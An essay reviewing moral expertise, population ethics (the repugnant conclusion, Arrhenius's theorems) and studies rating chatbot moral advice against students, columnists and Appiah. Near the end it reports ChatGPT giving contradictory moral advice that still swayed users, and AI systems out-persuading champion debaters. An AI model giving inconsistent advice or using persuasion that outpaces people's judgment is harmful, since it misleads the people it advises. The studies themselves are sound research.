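We could use easy moral cases to rule out some people as moral experts, but getting these cases right is weak evidence of insight, whether in a philosopher or a voter. We trust mathematicians with hard problems because they have solved problems we can check, and a long proof consists of the same kinds of steps as a short one. Hard moral cases, however, are usually hard because important considerations conflict, and easy cases don't test how well someone weighs such conflicts.

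Philosophers could also cite their record in past disputes. In 1958 Broad signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the repeal of the law against homosexual acts, nine years before Parliament changed it in England and Wales. A fair record would also include Aristotle's defence of slavery. Judging both men by today's majority opinion assumes that the majority is right, which is a particular problem if the purpose is to find experts who can correct it.

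Skill with arguments is easier to check, because tests of it have answers, or at least standards, that don't depend on anyone's view of the trolley problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention two studies in which philosophers did well on such tests. In one, they outperformed other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that includes the bat and the ball. In the other, philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

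Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes much of his work as showing that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most don't condemn someone who buys such shoes when the money could have saved a child's life in a poor country. Singer has examined several attempts to reconcile these beliefs and thinks they fail.

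If he is right, he has found a real mistake, and anyone can follow the reasoning without taking his word for it. But he accepts that people could respond either by condemning those who don't give or by deciding that it is not wrong to let the child drown. Very few will choose the second option, because they were already convinced that letting the child drown is wrong before they encountered any philosophy.

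### Deferring to an expert and learning from one

Suppose a philosopher tells a woman who has always eaten meat that eating it is wrong. She trusts him and stops, but the only reason she can give is that he told her so. Philosophers call this moral deference. Many people find it odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she trusted an accountant about her tax. Alison Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. The woman may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what to think about a similar case, such as wearing leather.

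Others reply that deferring is often sensible, particularly for someone with reason to distrust her own judgment. A slave owner would have done better to defer to almost any abolitionist. But he would first have had to recognise the abolitionist as the better judge, which is difficult for the reason McGrath gives.

The woman could instead ask the philosopher for his arguments and think them through. She would not need to establish first that he was an expert, just as the person who forgot to carry the 1 could check the sum without trusting the referee. She might find that she had overlooked something about the animals or had been making an exception for herself. She could also reject one of his moral premises, and he might have no further argument for it.

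An answer key made of philosophers' verdicts can't be used for this sort of learning, because it leaves out the reasons. A researcher who uses it to mark a machine defers to the philosophers, and so does anyone who trusts the score. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by asking philosophers how to mark the machine's reasoning, instead of asking for their verdicts.

### What agreement among philosophers adds

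Agreement among philosophers is still better evidence than agreement among hurried visitors to a website. Philosophers have spent decades looking for mistakes in one another's arguments about capital punishment, so the 75 per cent who oppose it are unlikely to have missed an obvious one. No ethical theory had the support of more than 37 per cent of respondents, so this majority almost certainly includes people with different theories, who may have reached the same verdict for different reasons. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, where capital punishment is legal in many states, so they were not simply repeating local law.

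But a large majority of experts is weaker evidence if they share a background, for the same reason that a shared prejudice among voters weakens the jury theorem. About four fifths of the respondents were men, and about the same share belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking universities. Religion seems to matter a great deal to views on abortion. The correlation between believing in God and thinking early abortion permissible was −0.65, where −1 would mean that the two views were exact opposites. Only 19 per cent of respondents believed in God. A profession with more believers would probably have produced a smaller majority on abortion, even if its members were just as skilled at moral argument.

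Some of the agreement may also concern facts on which philosophers have no special authority. Bertrand Russell held that if people take happiness as their only goal, whether capital punishment promotes it is a scientific question. A criminologist may be better able than a philosopher to answer it, and the answer would guide only people who accept that goal.

Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views might be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but that it is not clear whether it does. Where philosophers disagree about first principles, it is hard to see how counting their answers could help. Bourget and Chalmers's survey also asked whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value, and 38 per cent said yes, 29 per cent said no and the rest gave other answers. Set theorists would not treat that split as a reason to stop working on the problem. Similarly,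 only 26 more respondents favoured deontology than consequentialism, so hiring a few dozen different philosophers could have reversed the order without giving anyone a new reason to accept either theory.

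## Ethical theory and proof in the repugnant conclusion

A moral theory might replace a count of philosophers' opinions as the standard for marking a machine's answers, but the marker would first have to show which theory is right, because theories give different verdicts on whether to push the man off the footbridge. Anyone could then check an answer by applying that theory to the case, as mathematicians work out sums from the two rules for addition.

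### Leibniz, Bentham and moral calculation

In the seventeenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to invent a symbolic language in which people could reason about morals much as they reason about geometry. He wanted philosophers who disagreed to be able to pick up their pens and say, "Let us calculate," but he never completed the language.

In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a procedure for applying one moral theory. To judge an act, you list the pleasures and pains it will probably cause. You score each one for its intensity, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it will come and what further pleasures or pains it will lead to. Then you add up the scores for everyone affected. Bentham did not expect people to do this before every decision, but he thought their judgments would be more exact the more closely they followed it.

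Suppose we apply a simple version to the promise. Your company gives your dying friend eight hours of comfort, which we score at 3 units an hour, or 24 in all. Driving the stranger to hospital spares her ten hours of pain at 4 units an hour, or 40, so you should help her. Anyone can check that 40 is more than 24, but someone who scores the comfort at 6 units an hour gets 48 and the opposite verdict. We have no instrument to show which score is right. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, doubts that exact scores exist. He thinks five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

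The economist Francis Edgeworth, who developed Bentham's idea mathematically, asked in 1879 how the worst-off class would fare in a community run on these principles. He answered that they would be happy on balance, but he ruled out their misery because it was impractical, not because his theory condemned it. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) quotes him as writing that a lower limit would not be attainable "even if abstractedly desirable", partly because misery causes political unrest.

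### Two correct sums that disagree

Even if someone solved the problem of measurement, theories could still disagree about what to do with the numbers. Suppose we can measure how well each person's life goes. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life at 0.2 is barely worth living. We compare two possible populations:

| Number of people | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
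|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| 10 trillion | 0.2 | 2 trillion | 0.2 |

The second population is better on the total view because it has more welfare overall, while the first is better on the average view because it has more welfare per person. Both calculations are correct. The two views always agree about populations of the same size, but the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that they can disagree when the size varies. He accepted the total view.

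In 1984, Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to an implication of the total view. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit compares the larger population to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which can hold more milk than a few full bottles.

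### The mere addition argument

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Parfit found an argument for it that does not assume the total view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets it out using three populations. With numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Start with A, 10 billion people at 100. Add another 10 billion people at 40 without affecting the first group, and call the result A+. Adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make things worse, so A+ is not worse than A.
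2. Compare A+ with B, 20 billion people at 75. B has more total welfare (1.5 trillion against 1.4 trillion), a higher average (75 against 70) and no inequality, so B is better than A+.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B is better than A.

We can now start from B, add another 20 billion people at 30, and level everyone at 56.25. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared welfare level by a quarter, so after *n* rounds there are 10 × 2ⁿ billion people at 100 × (¾)ⁿ.

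| Rounds | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 1 | 20 billion | 75 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 56.25 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | 5.6 |
| 22 | about 42,000 trillion | 0.18 |

"Better than" is normally transitive, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Anyone who accepts the three steps in every round must therefore conclude that 42,000 trillion people at 0.18 would be better than 10 billion people at 100.

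An egalitarian might reject the first step, because everyone in A is equally well off and A+ is unequal. But in another version of the argument, the newcomers' arrival also raises the first group's welfare to, say, 101. To reject the step then, the egalitarian would have to hold that inequality with people who would not otherwise have existed outweighs a benefit to everyone who would have existed anyway.

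### Ways out and their costs

Philosophers have tried to block the argument at every step, and each attempt has a consequence that most people dislike.

| Way out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use average welfare | Adding one bad life can be better than adding many good ones |
| Give extra lives less value as numbers grow | Copying a good population many times over can produce a bad one |
| Count only welfare above a critical level | Adding people with lives worth living can be worse than adding someone in torment |
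| Hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone | Comparisons fail when different people would exist |
| Hold that no number of poor lives is better than enough excellent ones | Somewhere a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers |
| Deny that "better than" is transitive | Every available option can be worse than another |
| Deny that any life has positive welfare | No world is better than an empty one |

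In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2025) illustrates the first drawback with a population of ten people at welfare level 10. If we add 100 people at level 1, the average falls to 200/110, or about 1.8. If we instead add one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, the average falls only to 99/11, or 9. The average view therefore favours adding the one bad life over adding the 100 people at level 1, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

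*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that the average view also leads to the repugnant conclusion once we count everyone who has already lived. Suppose 1,000 trillion creatures have lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 10 billion people at 100 raises the overall average to about 0.001, while adding 10 trillion people at 0.2 raises it to about 0.002. The average view therefore ranks the second addition higher, just as the total view does.

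A critical-level theorist subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding the results together. If the amount is 1, the 10 trillion people at 0.2 count as −8 trillion, and the 10 billion at 100 count as nearly 1 trillion. The mere addition argument then works for 13 rounds and fails in the fourteenth, when the newcomers' welfare would be 0.95, below the critical level. But adding 1,000 people at 0.2 would count as −800 and adding one tormented person at −100 as only −101, so the theory implies that adding the tormented person would be less bad. Parfit thinks it unfair to call this implication sadistic, because critical-level theorists would regret the tormented life too, but he cannot see how their view could be true.

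He also objects to giving extra lives less and less value. It seems wrong to treat suffering that way, since the millionth tormented life is as bad as the first. But if the combined value of happy lives approaches a limit of 1,000 while each tormented life always counts as −10, a population with one tormented person for every million happy ones would become bad overall by the time it contained 100 tormented people.

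People who think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone face a different problem. Suppose an ill woman would have a child with a permanent disability if she conceived now, but a different child without the disability if she waited a few months. Most people think she should wait, but waiting would not be better for the first child, who would then never exist.

In 2016, Parfit preferred to avoid the repugnant conclusion by holding that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. He had once suggested that as we go down the series from A, the best things in life disappear one by one, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" are left. Critics reply that if each step is small enough, there must be some tiny loss that no increase in numbers can make up for.

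Parfit answers that we can compare very different lives only imprecisely. Being a fairly successful writer might be not worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor not worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But the first writer's life is worse than the second's. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, and the last population in a series could be worse than the first even if none is worse than the one before it. This is a serious objection to the third step of the mere addition argument, which assumes that B is better than A because A+ is "not worse". But anyone who makes this objection must accept that many moral comparisons have no exact answer.

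### What the impossibility theorems prove

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that explain why a painless way out is so hard to find. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, starts with five conditions that most people would want a ranking of populations to meet. In rough form, they are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
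2. Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
3. A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to almost the same level.
4. There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
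5. There are some numbers of excellent and terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking can meet all five conditions. The total view meets the first four but not the fifth. It ranks a population of 10 billion people at −100 and 15 trillion at 0.2 above one of 10 billion people at 100, because the first has a total of 2 trillion and the second has a total of 1 trillion. Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion, and someone could reject it while still accepting the original repugnant conclusion.

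His proof takes many pages, but Sakamoto gives a short one for a different set of conditions. One of them forbids the sadistic conclusion, so adding people with positive welfare must always be at least as good as adding people with negative welfare. This must hold even if one group has a single member and the other has a million, and however close to zero their welfare is. A continuity condition rules out sudden jumps in the ranking, so at zero itself, adding one person must be exactly as good as adding a million. The rest of the proof can use our two populations:

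1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 200 and add one person at 0. Sakamoto assumes that some such gain is large enough for the result to be at least as good, and we can suppose that 200 is enough.
3. Add more people at 0 until there are slightly more than 10 trillion people. By the argument above, this is exactly as good.
4. Share the 2 trillion units of welfare equally, which gives everyone just under 0.2. An equal distribution of the same total is at least as good.
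5. Raise everyone to 0.2, which is better.

Slightly more than 10 trillion people at 0.2 are therefore better than 10 billion at 100. The same steps work for any starting population and any positive level of welfare, so they lead to the repugnant conclusion. Sakamoto shows that we can avoid this conclusion by dropping the assumption in step 2 and keeping the rest. Adding one person at 0 would then make some populations worse, however much everyone else gained.

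Each of these theorems shows that certain conditions cannot all be true, but does not show which one is false. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes such results as a cycle in which the conditions require each outcome to be better than the next. The cycle can be broken at any point. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas restates the theorems in the form "these conditions imply a version of the repugnant conclusion". This form is logically equivalent, but it reads like an argument for accepting the conclusion.

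Knutsson (2024) would break the cycle by rejecting conditions like the second in Arrhenius's list, which lets gains to people whose lives are already worth living outweigh slight relief for someone in agony. He believes that happiness can never make up for another person's suffering, and that the best population has nobody in it. Most people find an empty world far worse than the result Knutsson avoids, but he can reply that this is only their intuition.

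Arrhenius's theorems also assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other, as Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*. Someone who thinks that no number of small improvements could turn a life of muzak and potatoes into an excellent one can reject this assumption and still accept all the theorems' conditions. Thornley then offers an impossibility result about risky prospects that does not need the assumption.

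Mathematicians have faced a similar choice. In 1901 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the principle that every property defines a set, and set theorists gave up the principle. They could test each replacement by checking whether it still yielded ordinary arithmetic, which nobody wanted to change. Moral philosophers also agree on some verdicts, but mostly about populations of fixed size, where the total and average views rank outcomes the same way.

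### The 2021 statement

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They also agree that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and that a theory's other features matter too and may prove decisive. The group includes Arrhenius's colleague Torbjörn Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, and John Broome, who has defended a critical level.

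The signatories do not say whether the conclusion is true, and they give different reasons for their claims. Some distrust the intuition against it because people cannot picture trillions of lives or may imagine a life barely worth living as a miserable one. Others think the theorems are good arguments for accepting it. Some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context, and others point out that real decisions may never involve such a choice.

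Parfit agrees that people can underestimate what large numbers add up to, but denies that this explains the intuition. He argues that we can understand the claim that *no* number of such lives would be better without picturing any particular number. This seems right, although a person can understand a claim about all numbers and still judge it poorly. In 2017 Parfit called some of his own earlier reasoning a "mistake", because people cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by calling their conclusions implausible.

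Critics objected to the form of the statement as well as its content. In an online discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim but thought it inappropriate to publish a paper mainly to shift attention. Another saw an appeal to authority, since the paper contained little new argument. Nobody had surveyed the field, so 30 equally prominent people might have signed the opposite statement. Dean Spears, one of the 29, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in fields where economists and philosophers work together.

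The critics are right that 29 signatures are weak evidence about population ethics, particularly when the signatories disagree about the reasons. But the first claim does not depend on the signatures, because if every theory has some repugnant implication, we cannot reject a theory just for having one.

### How people support a theory

Like mathematicians defending an axiom, moral philosophers can claim that a principle is obvious or point to what follows from it.

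Sidgwick tried the first in *The Methods of Ethics*, published in 1874. He thought a principle could serve as a self-evident starting point only if it passed four tests:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with other principles that seem self-evident.
4. Other competent people do not deny it.

One principle that Sidgwick thought passed his tests was that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Many people would say that the premises of the mere addition argument pass the first two tests. But together with the rejection of the repugnant conclusion they fail the third, and philosophers' disagreements make it hard for any of them to pass the fourth. Sidgwick's own theory also had trouble with the third test, because he found it self-evident that a person should seek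 his own greatest happiness and could not reconcile this with impartial concern for everyone.

The American philosopher John Rawls described the second method, reflective equilibrium, most fully in 1971. You begin with considered judgments, the ones you make calmly, with enough information and nothing to gain. You then look for principles that fit them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, until they all fit together. In the fuller version, you also consider rival theories and the best arguments for them. Any judgment can be revised, so someone could begin by finding the repugnant conclusion absurd and end by accepting it.

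Critics object that people who start with different convictions can reach different conclusions. Tännsjö is surer of the steps in the argument than of the intuition against its conclusion, so he accepts the conclusion. Knutsson is surest that happiness cannot make up for another person's misery, so he gives up the idea that adding happy people makes the world better. Both views could be consistent. A planter could also reach a consistent equilibrium in which slavery is permissible, if he started with enough confidence that his own people mattered more.

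Although Rawls did not claim that everyone would reach the same reflective equilibrium, his method can expose mistakes. A person who accepts all the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion has made at least one mistake, whatever the truth about morality. But the method tests only whether a person's beliefs are coherent, and two people with coherent beliefs can still disagree about what to do.

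### Parfit's claim that the main theories converge

In *On What Matters*, published in 2011, Parfit argued that the main theories agree much more than their supporters believe. He considered three accounts of the principles people should follow:

- the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose (a revised version of Kant's theory)
- the principles that nobody could reasonably reject (based on T. M. Scanlon's theory)
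- the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best (rule consequentialism)

Parfit argued that everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, and that nobody could reasonably reject principles everyone could rationally choose. The three accounts would then support the same principles. He compared each account's defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

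If Parfit is right, agreement among theories with such different starting points would be better evidence than agreement among people trained in the same tradition. But he revised the theories before comparing them, and Susan Wolf objected that his version of Kant's theory leaves out much of what Kantians value, particularly respect for a person's autonomy. In the survey of philosophers nine years later, respondents were still split fairly evenly between deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics.

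Convergence would not settle the question about populations. To tell which principles would make things go best, we have to know which outcomes are better. A rule consequentialist who accepts the total view and one who accepts the average view could choose different principles about how many children people should have.

### Weighing theories by their probability

Broome, writing about climate change, pointed out that people have to act before philosophers resolve these disagreements. Some philosophers propose that a person who is unsure which theory is true should treat that uncertainty like any other, by estimating the probability of each theory, multiplying it by how much better or worse an act would be if the theory were true, and adding up the results.

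Suppose you give a consequentialist theory a 60 per cent chance of being true and a deontological theory a 40 per cent chance. Helping the stranger is 10 units better than staying with your friend on the first theory, but staying is 20 units better on the second. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 for helping and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for staying, so you should stay, although you think it more likely than not that you ought to help. This can be sensible, just as it can be sensible to refuse a drug that will probably cure a rash but might kill you.

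The two theories have no common unit. If we halve the numbers on the deontological theory's scale, the case for staying is worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the verdict changes. Nothing in the theory makes one scale more correct than the other. We can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius because we can put both thermometers in the same water, but we have no comparable way to calibrate two moral theories against each other.

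In the first pair of populations, the total view ranks the larger one higher by 1 trillion units, and the average view ranks the smaller one higher by 99.8. If we use these figures as they are, the larger population ranks higher overall even if we give the total view a probability of only one in a billion, because a billionth of 1 trillion is 1,000, which is more than 99.8. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, two of the 29 signatories, found in 2017 that weighing theories by probability tends to favour total or critical-level views when populations are large, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely.

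One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the best and worst options are the same distance apart on each. In a choice between two options, the recommended option is then always the one that is better according to the more probable theory. But this treats a theory on which the choice is trivial the same as one on which the wrong choice is catastrophic, and the main reason for weighing theories was to take account of what is at stake.

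The probabilities need a defence too. A referee who gives the deontological theory a probability of only 20 per cent but keeps the original units gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 for helping and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for staying, so she would tell you to drive the stranger to hospital. To persuade you that 20 per cent is the better estimate, she would have to argue about the theory itself.

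## Blind comparisons of human and machine moral advice

Researchers can compare a machine's moral advice with a person's without writing an answer key, even when they cannot agree on a moral theory or on whose opinions to count. They show readers two answers to the same moral question, hide which one the machine wrote, and ask which is better.

### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in 2000. An interrogator talks about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can tell them apart no better than chance. They hoped to avoid disputes about ethical standards, since a Kantian and a consequentialist could both act as interrogators without first agreeing on a theory. But the result of such a conversation depends partly on skill in giving reasons, which matters more on some theories than on others. They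 therefore also suggested giving the interrogator descriptions of what the person and the machine had done, with identifying details removed.

They then noticed that a machine could fail by being too good, because the interrogator would recognise one that was consistently kinder or more honest than people are. In a second, comparative version, the interrogator has to say whether the machine or the person is less moral. The machine passes if she does not pick it more often than the person.

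Turing's critics had raised a similar problem when they said that a machine's accuracy at sums would give it away. But an interrogator comparing the players' arithmetic can do the sums herself, whereas she has only her own moral opinions to judge which player is more moral. If she thinks that promises always come first, she will favour a player who tells you to keep your promise to stay with a dying friend, and nobody can show her an error as they could in a sum.

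Allen, Varner and Zinser also saw that the comparison might set too low a standard. A machine could do better than the person overall while giving a few appalling answers, as Delphi did about genocide. They considered a stricter rule, that the machine must not do worse than the person in any single comparison. A machine that met this rule would still only have matched a person, and people often behave badly.

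### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions with written answers instead of conversations. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters helped pick the best student answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

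Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed its checks. They read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written half of them, and only seven guessed this when the researchers asked who the authors were. For each pair, they said which answer or author was better in ten respects, or that they had no preference. The table shows how many more of the ten pairs they judged in GPT-4's favor than in the students', on average.

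| Question | GPT-4's average lead, out of ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Which is more intelligent? | 2.96 |
| Which is more rational? | 2.40 |
| Which do you agree with more? | 2.10 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 1.54 |
| Which is more virtuous? | 1.17 |
| Which is fairer? | 1.12 |
| Which author is a better person? | 1.08 |
| Which is more compassionate, emotional or biased? | No clear difference |

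Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect, *r* = 0.64, calculated by dividing a test statistic of 10.88 by the square root of 286. It mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, rather than by how much. Averaged over the ten questions, the typical participant gave GPT-4 a lead of only 1.4 pairs.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven times in ten, and 80 per cent were right more than half the time (*r* = 0.74). GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one. When participants selected the differences they had noticed from a list, 70 per cent selected word choice, 70 per cent length, 58 per cent how emotional the explanations were, and 48 per cent how rational they were. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters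 and the students' 324.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the harmful acts than for the breaches of convention, yet they identified GPT-4 slightly less often for the harmful acts (about 70 per cent of the time, against 73).

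These ratings are also weak evidence of who reaches better verdicts. The student and GPT-4 both condemned the robbery at gunpoint, so readers were comparing two explanations of a verdict they already agreed with.

### Chatbots against advice columnists

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) chose stronger human competitors in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Readers found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful.

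Danica Dillion and colleagues published two comparisons in 2025. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants, and found the model's slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o's advice scored slightly higher than Appiah's on almost every measure, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

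According to Scientific American, the researchers claimed in an early draft that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title makes the weaker claim that a model "rivals" an expert ethicist in "perceived" moral expertise. The word "perceived" matters because readers' ratings can establish how expert the advice seemed to them, but not how good it was.

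In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that some of the columns in the GPT-4o study appeared before the model's training data ended, so Appiah's answers may have been in that data. For their own study, they tested GPT-4 on 20 of his columns published after its release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that readers would be less likely to choose based on style.

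In a pilot study, people who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. The difference was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.08), which could easily be due to chance. Other participants saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. The main study varied what people knew about the source of the advice.

| Group | What they saw | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
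|---|---|---|
| Pilot: online participants | Both answers, sources hidden | 59.6% |
| Pilot: business students | Both answers, sources hidden | 51.3% |
| Pilot: academics and clergy | Both answers, sources hidden | 55.5% |
| Main study: 219 people | The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Main study: 211 people | Both answers, sources shown | 46.8% |
| Main study: 212 people | Both answers, sources hidden | 53.7% |

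The panel of academics and clergy is a useful addition because its members are more likely than the public to notice a subtle flaw. But only 11 of them made these choices, so their slight preference for GPT-4 may be due to chance.

In the main study, people in the first group said they would rather consult a human expert, but many in the other groups, who read the advice, chose GPT-4's. Part of that difference may come from the question, because the first group said whom they would prefer to ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, and the group that knew the source chose GPT-4's about seven percentage points less often. On this evidence, readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's.

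### Answers that readers attribute to a machine

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios to people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, and collected a yes or no and a short justification for each. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar, or personal ones, such as pushing someone in front of it. Another 230 people, who knew that machines had written some of the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one and said whether they agreed with the answer and with its justification.

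They identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older version and 71 per cent with the newer one. The table shows whose answers they agreed with more and how large the difference was, measured as Cohen's *d*.

| Scenarios | By actual author | By the author readers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | People (0.58) | People (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemmas | No clear difference (0.19) | People (0.31) |
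| Personal dilemmas | Machine (0.49) | People (0.50) |

In the personal dilemmas, readers agreed more with the machine's answers but less with the answers they thought a machine had written. Garcia and colleagues call the second result an anti-AI bias, but readers may instead have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the readers guessed who wrote each answer. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned people to see authorship labels or not, so their seven-point drop is better evidence that the label itself makes a difference.

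The preference for the machine in personal dilemmas may have a simple explanation too. The researchers averaged readers' agreement with the yes-or-no answer and their agreement with the justification. The newer GPT-3.5 was less willing than people to approve of sacrificing someone in these cases, so readers who shared its reluctance would have agreed with its answer whatever they thought of its reasoning. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, had instead reported that the models were more willing than people to approve of such sacrifices.

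The researchers also had the newer version of GPT-3.5 make the older version's justifications look more human by shortening them and adding a few spelling mistakes. Readers then found the machine harder to spot and no longer favoured its answers in personal dilemmas. However, their preference for the older version's answers had not been statistically significant before the rewriting either (*d* = 0.31), so this is weak evidence that polished writing had caused the preference.

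All these models, including those in the two papers published in 2026, are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models would do. Garcia and colleagues call for new tests of how often readers identify the machine, how much they prefer its answers and how they treat answers they attribute to it. They consider the last result the most likely to hold for newer models, because they think it comes from people's loyalty to their own group.

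### What the ratings measure

A reader may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it matches what she already believed, or because it is long or well written. The participants in the test against undergraduates did not seem to separate these reasons much. Their ratings on the ten questions tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.82). They may have formed a good impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments, including which stranger was a better person.

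Length does not seem to fully explain why readers preferred ChatGPT's replies. Howe and colleagues repeated their survey with those replies cut to about the length of the columnists', and readers still preferred ChatGPT's. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, length and spelling mistakes influenced readers' guesses about the author but had no clear effect on whether readers agreed.

Style is harder to rule out. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which could partly explain its higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. Meincke and colleagues accept that their readers judged the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together, and that later studies should separate the two.

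Advice can influence people without being right. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five when the researchers changed only the wording of the question. Its advice still influenced what people thought about the sacrifice. Since the two recommendations contradict each other, either ChatGPT gave some people incorrect advice or there was no correct advice to give.

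### How machines out-argued champion debaters

Recent experiments on persuasion show how large the problem could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and 2026 as well as GPT-4o. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the proposals and prepared for about eight hours.

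The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, the researchers held the AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed. The AI systems then did no better than debaters who had since practised against them (difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI systems' earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly.

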